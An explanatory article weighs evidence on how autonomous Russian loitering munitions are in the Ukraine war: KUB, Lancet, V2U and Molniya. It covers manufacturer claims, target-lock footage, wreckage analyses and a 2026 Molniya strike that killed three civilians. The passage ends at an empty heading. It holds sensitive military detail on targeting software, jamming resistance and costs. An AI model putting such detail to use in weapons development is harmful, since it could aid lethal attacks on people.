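# Russian military AI: Lancet loitering munitions and autonomy in the Ukraine war

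## Loitering munitions, degrees of autonomy and the 2022 dispute over the KUB drone

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has fought with a growing range of unmanned weapons, several of which their makers advertise as using artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are small attack aircraft: the KUB and the Lancet, both developed by ZALA, and the later V2U and Molniya. Russia has also built ground robots, including the Uran-9 and the Marker. Analysts have disagreed about how autonomous these weapons are since the first weeks of the invasion, when a KUB was found on a street in Kyiv.

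The KUB and the Lancet are loitering munitions, drones with warheads that circle while an operator or onboard software looks for a target, then destroy themselves by diving into it. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, cite research that found manufacturers in up to 24 countries. They found that most manufacturers say their products keep a human "in the loop", meaning that the operator watches the drone's video over a two-way radio link, authorises the strike and can call it off. The exception usually cited is the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s. It circles in search of enemy radar emissions and dives on the source without anyone approving that particular attack, although it is unclear whether any army has used it this way.

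Aleksandr Zakharov founded ZALA in the Russian city of Izhevsk in 2003. Its early customers included the Interior Ministry and the gas company Gazprom, which used ZALA drones to monitor pipelines. ZALA has belonged to the Kalashnikov group, maker of the AK-47 rifle, since January 2015, according to Rostec (2019), the state corporation that part-owns Kalashnikov. ZALA sells both civilian drones and weapons, which caused much of the confusion in 2022.

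An ordinary attack drone relies on radio to exchange video and commands with its operator, and on satellite signals to determine its location. Jamming drowns out these signals. Gregory Allen, who directed a project on AI governance at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, predicted in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (CSIS, 2022) that both sides would deploy more jammers as the war went on, and that Russia would then want more autonomy in its drones. Ukraine had the same incentive. Footage from March 2024 shows a Ukrainian drone losing its signal just before impact and still hitting its target.

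Jamming is a reason to do without the radio link, but not without the operator's judgement. Both armies fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt, so a person stays in control to the end. Software that only finishes an attack the operator has begun also solves much of the problem. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons, makes a similar distinction. It treats Russian drones and missiles that keep guiding themselves after losing contact with the operator as an established fact, but cites Ukrainian intelligence for reports of weapons that search for and choose their own targets.

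### Four degrees of autonomy

Four arrangements cover nearly everything that makers claim for these weapons and that investigators have reported.

1. Remote piloting. A person flies the drone by video, picks the target and steers until impact. If jamming cuts the link, the attack usually fails.

2. Terminal guidance after a human choice. A person picks the target on a screen. Target lock, meaning software that keeps the drone's camera and course fixed on the chosen object, then steers the last seconds. Jamming that starts after the lock comes too late.

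3. Target recognition with operator confirmation. Software finds and classifies objects in the video, a tank or a fuel tank for instance, and marks them. A person approves a marked target before the attack begins, so the link has to survive at least until then.

4. Selection and attack without a human. After launch the software selects and attacks a target, and no person makes any further decision. This is a fully autonomous weapon. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to a drone of this kind.

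A munition that flies to coordinates fixed before launch is closest to terminal guidance. The autopilot does all the flying, but a person has chosen the spot, and the munition will strike it even if the target has driven off. One model of drone can also have several modes, so its degree of autonomy can vary from one attack to the next. Video of an attack seldom reveals that degree, because a dive onto a tank looks the same whether an operator or software picked the target.

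The US Defense Department distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in a directive issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The department lists fire-and-forget missiles as examples of semi-autonomous weapons. A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile, for instance, locks the seeker onto one tank's heat image, fires and takes cover. The missile operates automatically after launch, but it is semi-autonomous because the soldier selected the target.

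This test does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. The Javelin missile is not an autonomous weapon, even though its image processing was once state of the art. The Harpy, which has 1980s electronics, is autonomous whenever it hunts radars unaided. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and could override it.

Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out in July 2026 that nobody outside the department knows how broadly it interprets the definition's phrase "specific target groups", which might in theory cover a drone whose software picks out a particular formation. The directive is widely misread as a ban. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and think tanks keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The definition is useful only for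 comparison when applied to Russian weapons, which no American directive governs.

### The KUB-BLA and the WIRED story

Kalashnikov unveiled the KUB-BLA at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2019. It is a small flying wing that can fly for half an hour. Rostec called it one of Kalashnikov's "new intellectual weapons" and said its target could be assigned either by an operator setting coordinates by hand or through an image from the drone's guidance camera. The announcement contains no reference to AI or automatic recognition.

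When an operator sets the coordinates by hand, a person has clearly chosen the target. The image option can mean two things. An operator might mark an object in the live picture, which is terminal guidance after a human choice. Or soldiers might load a picture of the type of target they want destroyed and leave the software to search for a match, which would come close to full autonomy.

In March 2022, photographs spread on social media of a drone on a Kyiv street with its nose crushed and its warhead unexploded. Weapons experts identified it as a KUB-BLA (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*). Citing PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, Kallenborn (2022), in *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?*, gave the more alarming account of the drone's image option, in which soldiers upload an image and onboard AI recognises and classifies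 objects in real time. The same month, WIRED magazine ran a story headlined "Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare", though it added that it was unclear whether the drone had operated autonomously in Ukraine. Other outlets repeated the story without that caveat.

### Allen's reply

In a 2022 commentary for CSIS, Allen traced WIRED's claim to the 2019 announcement of the KUB and a press release about a ZALA system called Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification.

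Kalashnikov's press release concerned a line of drones for industry and agriculture, and mentioned neither the KUB nor any military use. Allen adds a technical reason not to assume that the software could simply be transferred to the KUB. Recognition software learns from labelled images, which have to resemble what the camera will see in use. A company can photograph its commercial customers' sites as often as it likes, but in peacetime it has few chances to film enemy vehicles from the height and angle of an attacking drone, and satellite pictures are no substitute. The press release is therefore not evidence about the KUB, but this does not rule out that ZALA tried the software on the weapon anyway. The training-data problem was also already easing because the war, as Allen notes, was giving Russia its best opportunity yet to collect images of NATO equipment.

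He then argues that the 2019 announcement's phrase about taking a target from the camera's image describes how many precision weapons work, including ones with no advanced AI. A Rostec executive had called the KUB a "domestic analogue" of the Israeli Orbiter 1K, which looks nearly identical. Operators of the Orbiter watch its video at a ground station and select targets in it. The drone then stays locked on and flies itself to the target. If the KUB works the same way, it belongs in the same category as the Javelin. The comparison is only suggestive, since similar airframes can carry different software. Still, it gives the ambiguous phrase an ordinary meaning, and those who read the phrase as describing autonomous target selection offered no further evidence.

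Allen's last argument is that Kalashnikov would have advertised the KUB's ability to choose targets if it had one. The company was promoting the drone hard, both at home and to foreign buyers, and boasted of its use in Ukraine. It had also spoken openly of wanting a "fully automated combat module" built on neural networks, and it advertised the Lancet as able to find and hit a target autonomously. Allen accepts that someone might have upgraded the KUB before the invasion, but calls this doubtful and notes that nobody had produced evidence of it.

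That argument relies on the company's silence, so it holds only if Kalashnikov would have mentioned such a capability. Its later statements mostly support that assumption. In August 2022 its president, Alan Lushnikov, described fire-and-forget munitions as the main focus of future production, according to Air Recognition's *Kalashnikov Group plans to further develop loitering munitions*. Two years later he said the group was still working on automatic targeting for the final stretch of a loitering munition's flight, according to *Гарантированное поражение противника* (2024), on the Russian news site www1.ru. The KUB that fell on Kyiv may therefore have had even less autonomy than Allen attributed to it. Kalashnikov did advertise AI on a later munition, the Rus-PE. In early 2026, TASS reported, the company promoted a seeker for it that uses AI to detect and identify targets automatically.

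In independent research a year after the WIRED story, Bode and Watts searched open sources on loitering munitions around the world and found references to AI in only two fielded models, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. On this evidence, Allen was very probably right about the KUB of 2022.

### The KUB in use and its later versions

Russia used the KUB in Syria's Idlib province before using it in Ukraine. In May 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry published footage of one attacking an American-made M777 howitzer. By December 2023 the Lostarmour project, which catalogues such footage, had counted at least 44 documented uses, few for a war of this scale. None of this material shows who or what picked the target. The basic model's guidance seems to have changed little. *Давид против Голиафа* (www1.ru, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Kalashnikov was still describing a munition that flies to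 coordinates known in advance.

The newer KUB drones differ in how they are guided. The KUB-10E, a larger version whose first combat footage appeared in January 2025, relies on satellite navigation and preset coordinates, according to www1.ru (2025). Its software therefore cannot select targets, and the drone is vulnerable to satellite jamming.

The KUB-2, which observers also first saw in combat in January 2025, has a camera that does more. At an arms fair in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, Kalashnikov showed an export version, the KUB-2-2E, with three modes: preset coordinates, manual control by live video, and autonomous optical targeting. Khomenko (2026), in *Russia Shows Off AI-Enabled KUB-2-2E Attack Drone for Export*, inferred onboard AI from the third mode. That may well be right, but "autonomous targeting" in a sales display is as ambiguous as the camera image was in 2019, and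 could refer to a target lock.

A Russian military source is more specific about the version in service. Zvezda's *Дроноводы объяснили уникальность барражирующего боеприпаса «КУБ-2»* (2026), an October 2026 report from an artillery brigade by the Defence Ministry's television channel, credits the KUB-2 with "elements of artificial intelligence" and an ability to lock onto and hit a target by itself. According to the report, crews of reconnaissance drones find the targets and the KUB-2's operator marks the object through the camera. If jamming then suppresses the video, the drone completes the attack using the given image or coordinates. This is terminal guidance towards a target that a person has chosen. The 2019 announcement also referred to an image or coordinates, in nearly the same words, but did not spell out the operator's role. The description of a later model does not prove what the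 2019 wording meant, but it fits Allen's reading better than WIRED's.

Of the Kub versions, the Kub-10ME has the most ambitious claims and the least evidence to support them. Kalashnikov announced it in February 2026 with a stated range of more than 100 km. Rostec's *Kalashnikov Created Russia's First Tactical Guided Munition* (2026) promotes its electro-optical guidance against moving targets and better protection against jamming, but does not mention AI. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Kub-10ME*, saw no sign of autonomy in the release and inferred that jammers could still attack the link to the operator. UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, found no open-source images of the weapon in combat or in production, and suspected a coordinated marketing campaign.

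In August, Lushnikov told TASS that the Kub-10ME had an AI-supported seeker and would soon appear at the front, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline'*. Either Kalashnikov added the feature in the six months after its launch announcement, or it left the feature out of that announcement. The second possibility would weaken Allen's last step, because the company's failure to mention AI in a document would then prove little.

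Even taken at face value, the August claim does not amount to full autonomy. Yuri Knutov, a historian of Russia's air defence forces, told the radio station Govorit Moskva that operators must confirm every target the Kub-10ME's AI finds. He presents this as the main difference between Russian and foreign practice (*Военный эксперт не увидел рисков при внедрении элементов ИИ в боеприпасы*, 2026), which sounds more like advocacy than a specification. If he is right, the Kub-10ME combines target recognition with operator confirmation. Speaking for the maker, Lushnikov said the munition works as a pair with the Skat 350M, a drone that scouts and relays radio signals, which fits Knutov's account. Rozouvan could not establish whether the Kub-10ME needs the relay to strike at its full range, but a relay is most useful to a weapon that still has an operator.

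## Lancet: how it strikes and how much it does by itself

ZALA unveiled the Lancet at a Moscow arms show in June 2019, four months after Kalashnikov presented the KUB. It came in two sizes, the Lancet-3 with a payload of up to 3 kg and the Lancet-1 with 1 kg, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023). Russian forces tested it in Syria from late 2020, and the first footage of one in Ukraine appeared in July 2022. ZALA has since extended the flight time and fitted heavier warheads. Later types have factory names such as Izdeliye-51 ("product 51"). The company has made its boldest claims about Izdeliye-53, a tube-launched version announced in July 2023.

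Published ranges run from 30 km to well over 100 km, partly because some measure how far the munition can fly and others how far away its operator can still control it. Khomenko, in *Russian AI-Controlled Lancet Drone Reportedly Reaches Kyiv's City Center*, cites Russian claims of 90 km and even 136 km, but gives a typical range of about 50 km, which mainly reflects the reach of the radio link. In autumn 2023 Lancets hit two Ukrainian combat jets at an airbase about 65 km from the nearest Russian-held territory. ZALA (2026) now advertises strikes at more than 100 km. Relay drones can extend the radio link, but without a relay, a Lancet beyond its operator's reach has to rely on its own software or fly to fixed coordinates.

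The Lancet's export price is about 3 million rubles, or $37,000, but the CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) uses the common estimate of around $50,000. Russia launched roughly 400 Lancets in September 2025, a fraction of the number of cheaper Molniya drones it launched that month.

### The battlefield record

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, singled out the Lancet in a November 2023 essay as difficult to counter, and Ukrainian gun crews put wire netting around their howitzers to stop it. Most of the figures on Lancet strikes come from Lostarmour, the Russian project that also counted KUB attacks. By the end of February 2024 it had listed 1,163 Lancet strikes, with 363 targets destroyed, 615 damaged and 92 missed. The outcome of most of the others was unclear. Nearly half of the targets were artillery.

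Those figures imply that 84% of Lancets hit something, which is almost certainly too high. Lostarmour works from published video, and a crew that misses has little reason to publish. The project is also not neutral. Isegoria's *The Lancet operates in a hunter-killer team* (2025) quotes the journalist David Hambling, who says it has a semi-official role supplying data to ZALA. A hit can also leave a gun in working order. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a Ukrainian officer who told RUSI, a British defence think tank, that he had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times although it was still in service.

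Later totals have the same problem. Defense Mirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025) credits the Lancet with destroying more than 1,070 towed howitzers, over 80 rocket launchers and over 80 air-defence systems. If Lancets still destroyed 31% of their targets, as in Lostarmour's earlier count, 4,000 uses would yield about 1,250 destroyed targets of all kinds. Those three categories would account for nearly all of them, leaving almost none for tanks and self-propelled guns. Either the weapon has become much more lethal or the list includes guns that were only damaged.

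The monthly figures better show how the weapon works. Lostarmour recorded 180 strikes in August 2024, 81 in September, 100 in October and only 24 in the first half of November. Hambling observed that Ukrainian interceptor drones were bringing down few Lancets but were shooting down the reconnaissance and communications drones that Lancet crews relied on.

### How a strike works

A Lancet attack begins with a reconnaissance drone, often an Orlan-10 or a SuperCam, which films the area behind the Ukrainian front and sends the video to a ground station. People there select the target. According to Bondar, the station then generates coordinates and sends them to the munition with selected imagery, either before launch or during its approach.

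Two trained soldiers operate the Lancet and launch it from a catapult, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. The munition flies towards the coordinates while an operator on the ground watches through its nose camera. Once the target comes into view, the operator puts the Lancet into a dive at up to 300 km/h and either steers it to the target or lets the software do so. The reconnaissance drone often stays to film the impact.

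Bondar calls this a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which the Lancet mostly carries out decisions that people on the ground have made. Software might still do two jobs. The first is finding the target again in the camera image, since coordinates only bring the munition close and a vehicle may have moved after the reconnaissance drone saw it. The second is keeping the Lancet on course during the dive, when it is low and jamming is most likely to cut the link. Claims about the Lancet's autonomy can refer to either job, often without making clear which.

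Soldiers under attack also cannot tell how much the Lancet does by itself. An air-defence specialist in Ukraine's 47th Brigade told the Kyiv Independent that the Lancet can see the silhouette of equipment hidden in bushes from far away and dives at it "like a falcon", but a good operator watching the video would produce the same effect.

### Target lock and its failures, 2023–2024

By 2022, Kalashnikov was advertising the Lancet as able to find and hit targets autonomously. In July 2023, Aleksandr Zakharov, ZALA's founder and chief designer, told the state television channel Rossiya-1 that ZALA had tested Izdeliye-53 on the battlefield in "fully autonomous mode, without the involvement of humans". The company also said that dozens of these drones could fly as a swarm and divide targets among themselves. The programme showed the drones folded in their tubes and a blurred launch, but showed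 their flight only as an animation.

Nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm any of this. In November 2023, Andrii Yusov, a spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR), said there was no evidence that Russia was using Izdeliye-53 on a large scale and that the Russian claims could not be verified. In early 2024, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the Lancet-3's advertised ability to identify and engage targets by itself "unverified", according to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*.

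On 18 October 2023 a Lancet attacked an RM-70 rocket launcher near Toretsk, and a recording of the operator's screen soon appeared on Russian Telegram channels. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone*, the operator holds the launcher inside a large square frame, a green border closes around it, and the message "target acquired" appears. The crosshair then stays on the launcher until impact. Telegram channels attributed the attack to Izdeliye-53, but the footage suggested an ordinary Lancet, probably with new software.

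The operator already had the frame over the launcher when the software responded, which suggests that a person chose the target and the software then kept a target lock on it. The Kyiv Independent, however, writing about what appears to be the same video, thought the message implied that the drone had found and engaged the launcher autonomously. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, writes that Russia first used target-lock software on the Lancet-3, in mid to late 2023.

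The Lancet's target lock did not always work. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, then veers away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. This failure is among the better evidence that the software was steering at all. Breaking Defense points out that a box around a target might only be a visual aid for an operator who is still flying the drone. But an operator with a working link would be unlikely to abandon an armoured vehicle for a pile of debris. The swerve also suggests that the software was tracking a patch of the image and could not reliably recognise a vehicle.

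Two weeks later, on 14 February, Hambling reported in Forbes that the lock message and the box had disappeared from recent Lancet videos. He concluded that ZALA had released the feature too early and withdrawn it. Pettyjohn thought this was probable, as did Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA and Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory. Kott added that he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist.

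Hambling's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on about two weeks of videos that Russians chose to post. ZALA might have changed the display and kept the guidance, or asked units to stop showing it. A withdrawal would fit the debris incident and the other glitches that Stepanenko reports from that winter.

Any withdrawal was brief. Later in 2024, the Lancet's targeting display began to show vehicle names, such as the Leopard 2 tank and the 2S1 Gvozdika self-propelled gun, in place of the general lock message. SOFX, a military news site, saw this as a new level of autonomy that might let the Lancet select targets without direct human intervention. The labels do indicate a real change, because software has to compare an object with examples of known vehicles to label it "Leopard 2", while a lock only requires following a shape. Two years of war had supplied the training pictures that Allen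 thought Russia lacked in 2022.

Labelling a vehicle is different from deciding to attack it. The label may help the operator choose a target, or it may describe one the operator has already chosen. SOFX itself notes that reconnaissance drones continued to find the targets and direct the Lancet towards them.

### "Ira" and IRRA

The most direct account of the software in use comes from a Lancet operator, who says in a Russian interview cited by Bondar that he can switch on an aid called "Ira" in the last phase of an attack. It "takes over and does the job", he says, even against fast-moving armoured vehicles. By his account, a person decides when the software takes control.

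Bondar searched open sources for the name and found it, spelled IRRA, in descriptions of ZALA's civilian drones. IRRA is image-analysis software that runs on the drone. During the flight, it examines ordinary and thermal video for signs of damage along energy infrastructure or, when emergency services use it, for fire hotspots and the edges of floods. When it finds something, it classifies the object, marks it in the video and sends its position to the ground station. Operators therefore do not have to watch all the footage or wait for the drone to land before analysing it.

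In war, a reconnaissance drone that uses the same steps to mark a howitzer and calculate its position has done much of the preparation for a Lancet strike. Bondar therefore describes IRRA as the software that connects reconnaissance to attack, but notes that only some of ZALA's models work together in this way.

When Bondar's report appeared in April 2026, the main evidence linking the operator's "Ira" to the civilian product was the similar name. ZALA confirmed two months later that the Lancet carries IRRA, so the evidence is stronger for the Lancet than for the KUB. But ZALA must have trained the Lancet's version on military images, so the shared name is weak evidence of how well that version performs.

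Observers can easily credit the software with an operator's work, as a claimed success against a sea drone shows. On 4 June 2025 ZALA announced that a Lancet had disabled a Magura V7, a Ukrainian uncrewed boat armed with two Sidewinder anti-aircraft missiles, according to TASS's *Russia uses Lancet loitering munition in protecting Crimea, destroying unmanned boats*. A fast boat is hard to hit, and Bondar lists the strike among reported improvements that point towards a larger role for AI once an attack has begun.

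Ukrainian technical specialists who spoke to CSIS doubted that software had guided this attack. They thought the manoeuvres in the video were hard to explain as an onboard algorithm's own decisions and looked more like a person steering throughout the final approach. Their assessment makes the Magura hit poor evidence that the Lancet has automatic guidance, but it does not show that the Lancet lacks it, because they too were judging from video, and of only one attack.

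### Wreckage and statements from 2026

On 16 March 2026, parts of a drone fell near the Independence Monument in central Kyiv. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express identified it as a new Lancet with AI that could navigate, search for targets and attack without constant contact with an operator. According to Khomenko's summary, its evidence included coloured circles on the wreckage that resembled markings on the V2U, a Russian drone for which the evidence of autonomy is stronger. Such markings may help drones in a group recognise one another. The distance also seemed to need explaining, since Kyiv is more than 200 km from Russia, though only about 90 km from Belarus.

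Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, rejected this the same day. He said in Interfax-Ukraine's *No Lancets can reach Kyiv* (2026) that no Lancet had the battery or radio range to reach Kyiv. He said Russia had probably dropped the debris from Shahed long-range attack drones to create a sensation, and added that it was too early to be sure.

A day later he changed his account and said Russia had sent about 40 real Lancets towards Kyiv, after replacing their warheads with extra batteries and waiting for a favourable wind. He said Shaheds carrying Lancet fragments flew with them. He thought the aim was to show the Russian public and leadership a Lancet in Kyiv, whatever it took, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Minister advisor* (2026). He also suspected that the manufacturer wanted publicity to win new orders, according to UNN's *Russia launched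 an information operation and deployed 40 "Lancets" on Kyiv*.

Beskrestnov could only guess at Russian motives. He said that an operator can control a Lancet by radio over such a distance while it flies at an altitude of 1.5 km, but cannot guide it down to attack something on the ground. On his account, the flight therefore needed no AI, and without warheads the drones had little use for an ability to choose targets. The coloured circles painted on the drones remain unexplained, but they are weak evidence of what the software can do.

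On 23 March, HUR identified the debris as a Lancet and said that Russia might have upgraded the weapon. It also said that an operator guides the Lancet in real time, and that Russia is trying to add autonomous elements using AI modules based on Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer made for robotics and image processing. The English versions of the statement differ in an important word. ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) uses "autonomous targeting", which might include choosing a target, while Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* (2026) uses "autonomous guidance", which might mean only steering towards one.

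The presence of a computer does not show whether the Lancet selects its own targets, because the same hardware can run a simple tracker or a program that selects targets. Ukrainian officials displayed a Lancet with Nvidia chips in March 2023, months before the first lock appeared on video. HUR's remark about the operator deserves more weight, because the directorate publishes such findings to build support for sanctions on Western electronics, and a Lancet that selected targets by itself would have served that purpose better.

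Russian accounts from the following months make bigger claims, but they disagree. In May www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) reported that IRRA recognises types of target and guides the munition to their weak points. It also said the Lancet can find, identify and attack a target independently under jamming, though it mentioned the operator's absence only for the final part of the attack.

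ZALA itself gave a narrower and more precise description at a naval show in June. The software marks potential targets, but it locks onto one and follows it only "after the operator's confirmation." If the link then fails, the munition can still complete the attack. The Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) ran this under a headline about the Lancet finishing an attack without human involvement. That is accurate about the last seconds, but misleading because the operator still confirms the target. ZALA did not say what happens if jamming cuts the link before the operator has confirmed a target. If the Lancet attacked anyway, it would be a fully autonomous weapon.

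Footage from August shows a Lancet of Russia's 42nd Motor Rifle Division attacking Ukrainian equipment, with the target lock and recognition process visible on screen. Lenta.ru reported that the Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika had guessed, from the detection distance and "indirect signs", that the drone gathers several characteristics of an object and then classifies it as suitable for attack. Even if the guess is correct, the footage adds little, because this could be the step in which IRRA marks a target for the operator to approve.

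The evidence supports the view that in at least some Lancet attacks since late 2023, a human chose the target and terminal guidance then steered the munition to it. The 2026 model is best described as having target recognition with operator confirmation, although this description relies heavily on ZALA's own claims. The company had a commercial reason to claim more, as Zakharov had done three years earlier. His battlefield test may have taken place, but no published footage or wreckage shows a Lancet choosing its own target. Full autonomy may be close, however, because once the software can find, identify and follow a tank, ZALA could remove the operator's confirmation without building a new weapon.

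## V2U and Molniya: drones found without a link to an operator

In the June 2025 report that dated the Lancet's first target lock, Stepanenko argued more broadly that the "battlefield AI revolution" had not yet arrived. Neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Both had drones with target lock, but an operator still had to choose the target.

Even target lock worked poorly on small drones. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested it for almost two years called the technology "raw" in May 2025. Its drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones instead. Stepanenko also thought Russia was short of data. Ukraine could train its software on Delta, a system that pools information from drones, satellites and ground sensors, while Russia was still trying to build an equivalent.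 The Kremlin was tightening control over the volunteer engineers behind much of Russia's drone innovation, which she thought might slow them down.

Stepanenko reported one exception, on 18 May 2025, when a Ukrainian radio-warfare specialist saw six Russian drones flying together, their wings painted in different colours. The drones reportedly navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images, and selected and attacked targets without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, at least twice the number of Lancets launched that September, so either the test programme was very large or the figure describes a few busy days.

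### V2U

The drone with coloured wings matches the V2U, a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg. Bondar puts the range at 40–60 km for the battery-powered version and more than 100 km for a petrol version. Her account of the V2U relies on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted drones, whereas much of what is known about the KUB and the Lancet originally came from advertising.

The examiners found that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile-phone network, through which an operator could have watched the video and intervened. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so no operator could have approved a target after launch. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* mentions one of these later drones, which Ukrainian forces intercepted on the Pokrovsk front in October.

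The V2U has a Jetson computer, the same type that HUR reported in the Lancet. Bondar writes that it reportedly runs a neural network trained to detect vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. She adds that the network works from contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying objects. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her description, because software that can search for vehicles must be able to distinguish them from other objects.

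V2Us have flown in formations of six or seven, at staggered heights. When air defences hit one, the others reportedly take evasive action and then regroup. Since nobody has detected continuous radio traffic between them, Bondar suggests that the drones recognise one another by their painted wings, but she says she cannot confirm this.

In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as evidence that the group chose its own target. But V2Us intercepted a month later still had modems, so an operator might have seen the vehicles and redirected the group. Later V2Us were found without a link to an operator, which rules out that explanation for them, but the best-documented change of target is the earlier May incident.

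In April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", citing the drones' lack of communications, onboard computer and behaviour in flight. The lack of communications shows that an operator did not control the later drones. The computer and flight behaviour make it probable that software chose their targets, but both depend on second-hand descriptions, so "likely" is appropriate.

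Other specialists disagreed. *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a 2026 Euromaidan Press article, draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. Stepanenko, an interviewee, said the "automatic decision-making component is still missing". A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard thought nobody had made a drone that could search for, identify and attack targets reliably at scale. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see.

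Much of this disagreement is about reliability, which does not affect whether a weapon counts as fully autonomous. The interviews are good evidence that such weapons worked badly and were rare, but weaker evidence that Russia had not sent any into combat. One developer interviewed for the same article said both sides already had the capability but were not yet using it widely.

Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who had commented on the Lancets over Kyiv, said in September 2026 that AI-driven V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv that May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He also said Russia had begun fitting AI to the Molniya, a much more common drone.

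### Molniya: a cheap drone with a simple target lock

Civilian engineers and volunteers designed the Molniya ("lightning") in garage workshops. Reports of its use at the front began in May 2024. Bondar writes that the government then financed larger-scale production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it. She sees this as a pattern in which the state lets volunteers experiment and then takes over whatever works. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has said he is fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly".

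This result was better than Stepanenko had expected from state control. She had cited a centre that the Defence Ministry set up in late 2023 at the base of a volunteer battalion, also called Sudoplatov. The centre reportedly produced cheap, ineffective drones that were vulnerable to Ukrainian jamming.

The first Molniya could fly 30–40 km and the twin-engined Molniya-2 about 80 km. The ordinary attack versions use terminal guidance. Once an operator has locked onto a target, the software tracks it as a moving object that stands out from its background. The software does not identify the object, so it would track a tractor the same way as a tank. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version has this basic function, which made terminal guidance standard on one of Russia's cheapest attack drones by late 2025.

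A Molniya initially cost about $300, and one with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The usual estimate for a Lancet is $50,000. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million, a little over half the $20 million for the Lancets. Judging which weapon is better value would also require knowing how often each one hits and how much damage it does. The number of launches indicates how many Molniyas Russia could convert if it developed targeting software that worked on them. Adding a Jetson, which costs a few hundred dollars, might double the price of the most basic model, but the drone would still be far cheaper than a Lancet.

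### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya heading for a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Three days later, Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that Ukraine had shot down an autonomous Molniya, the first confirmed case. Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, announced the shootdown. The New York Times published the full account of the fatal attack on 24 August. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the debris.

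The drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's summary of the findings, *NYT* (2026). The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and its officials said Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May.

The computer's contents were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that they found terrain images, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They also found code showing which types of object the software was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

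The investigators inferred from this that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, the software was to find a type of object it could recognise, most likely a propane tank, and steer into it. The local air-defence command said Russia had been aiming these drones at tanks and pumps at petrol stations, and at military recruitment offices. The reason Russia chose these targets is unknown. Petrol stations do not move, so Russia could have attacked them with preset coordinates alone. That makes them convenient for a trial, but also makes it harder to tell from a hit whether the software selected a target.

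### What the wreckage can prove

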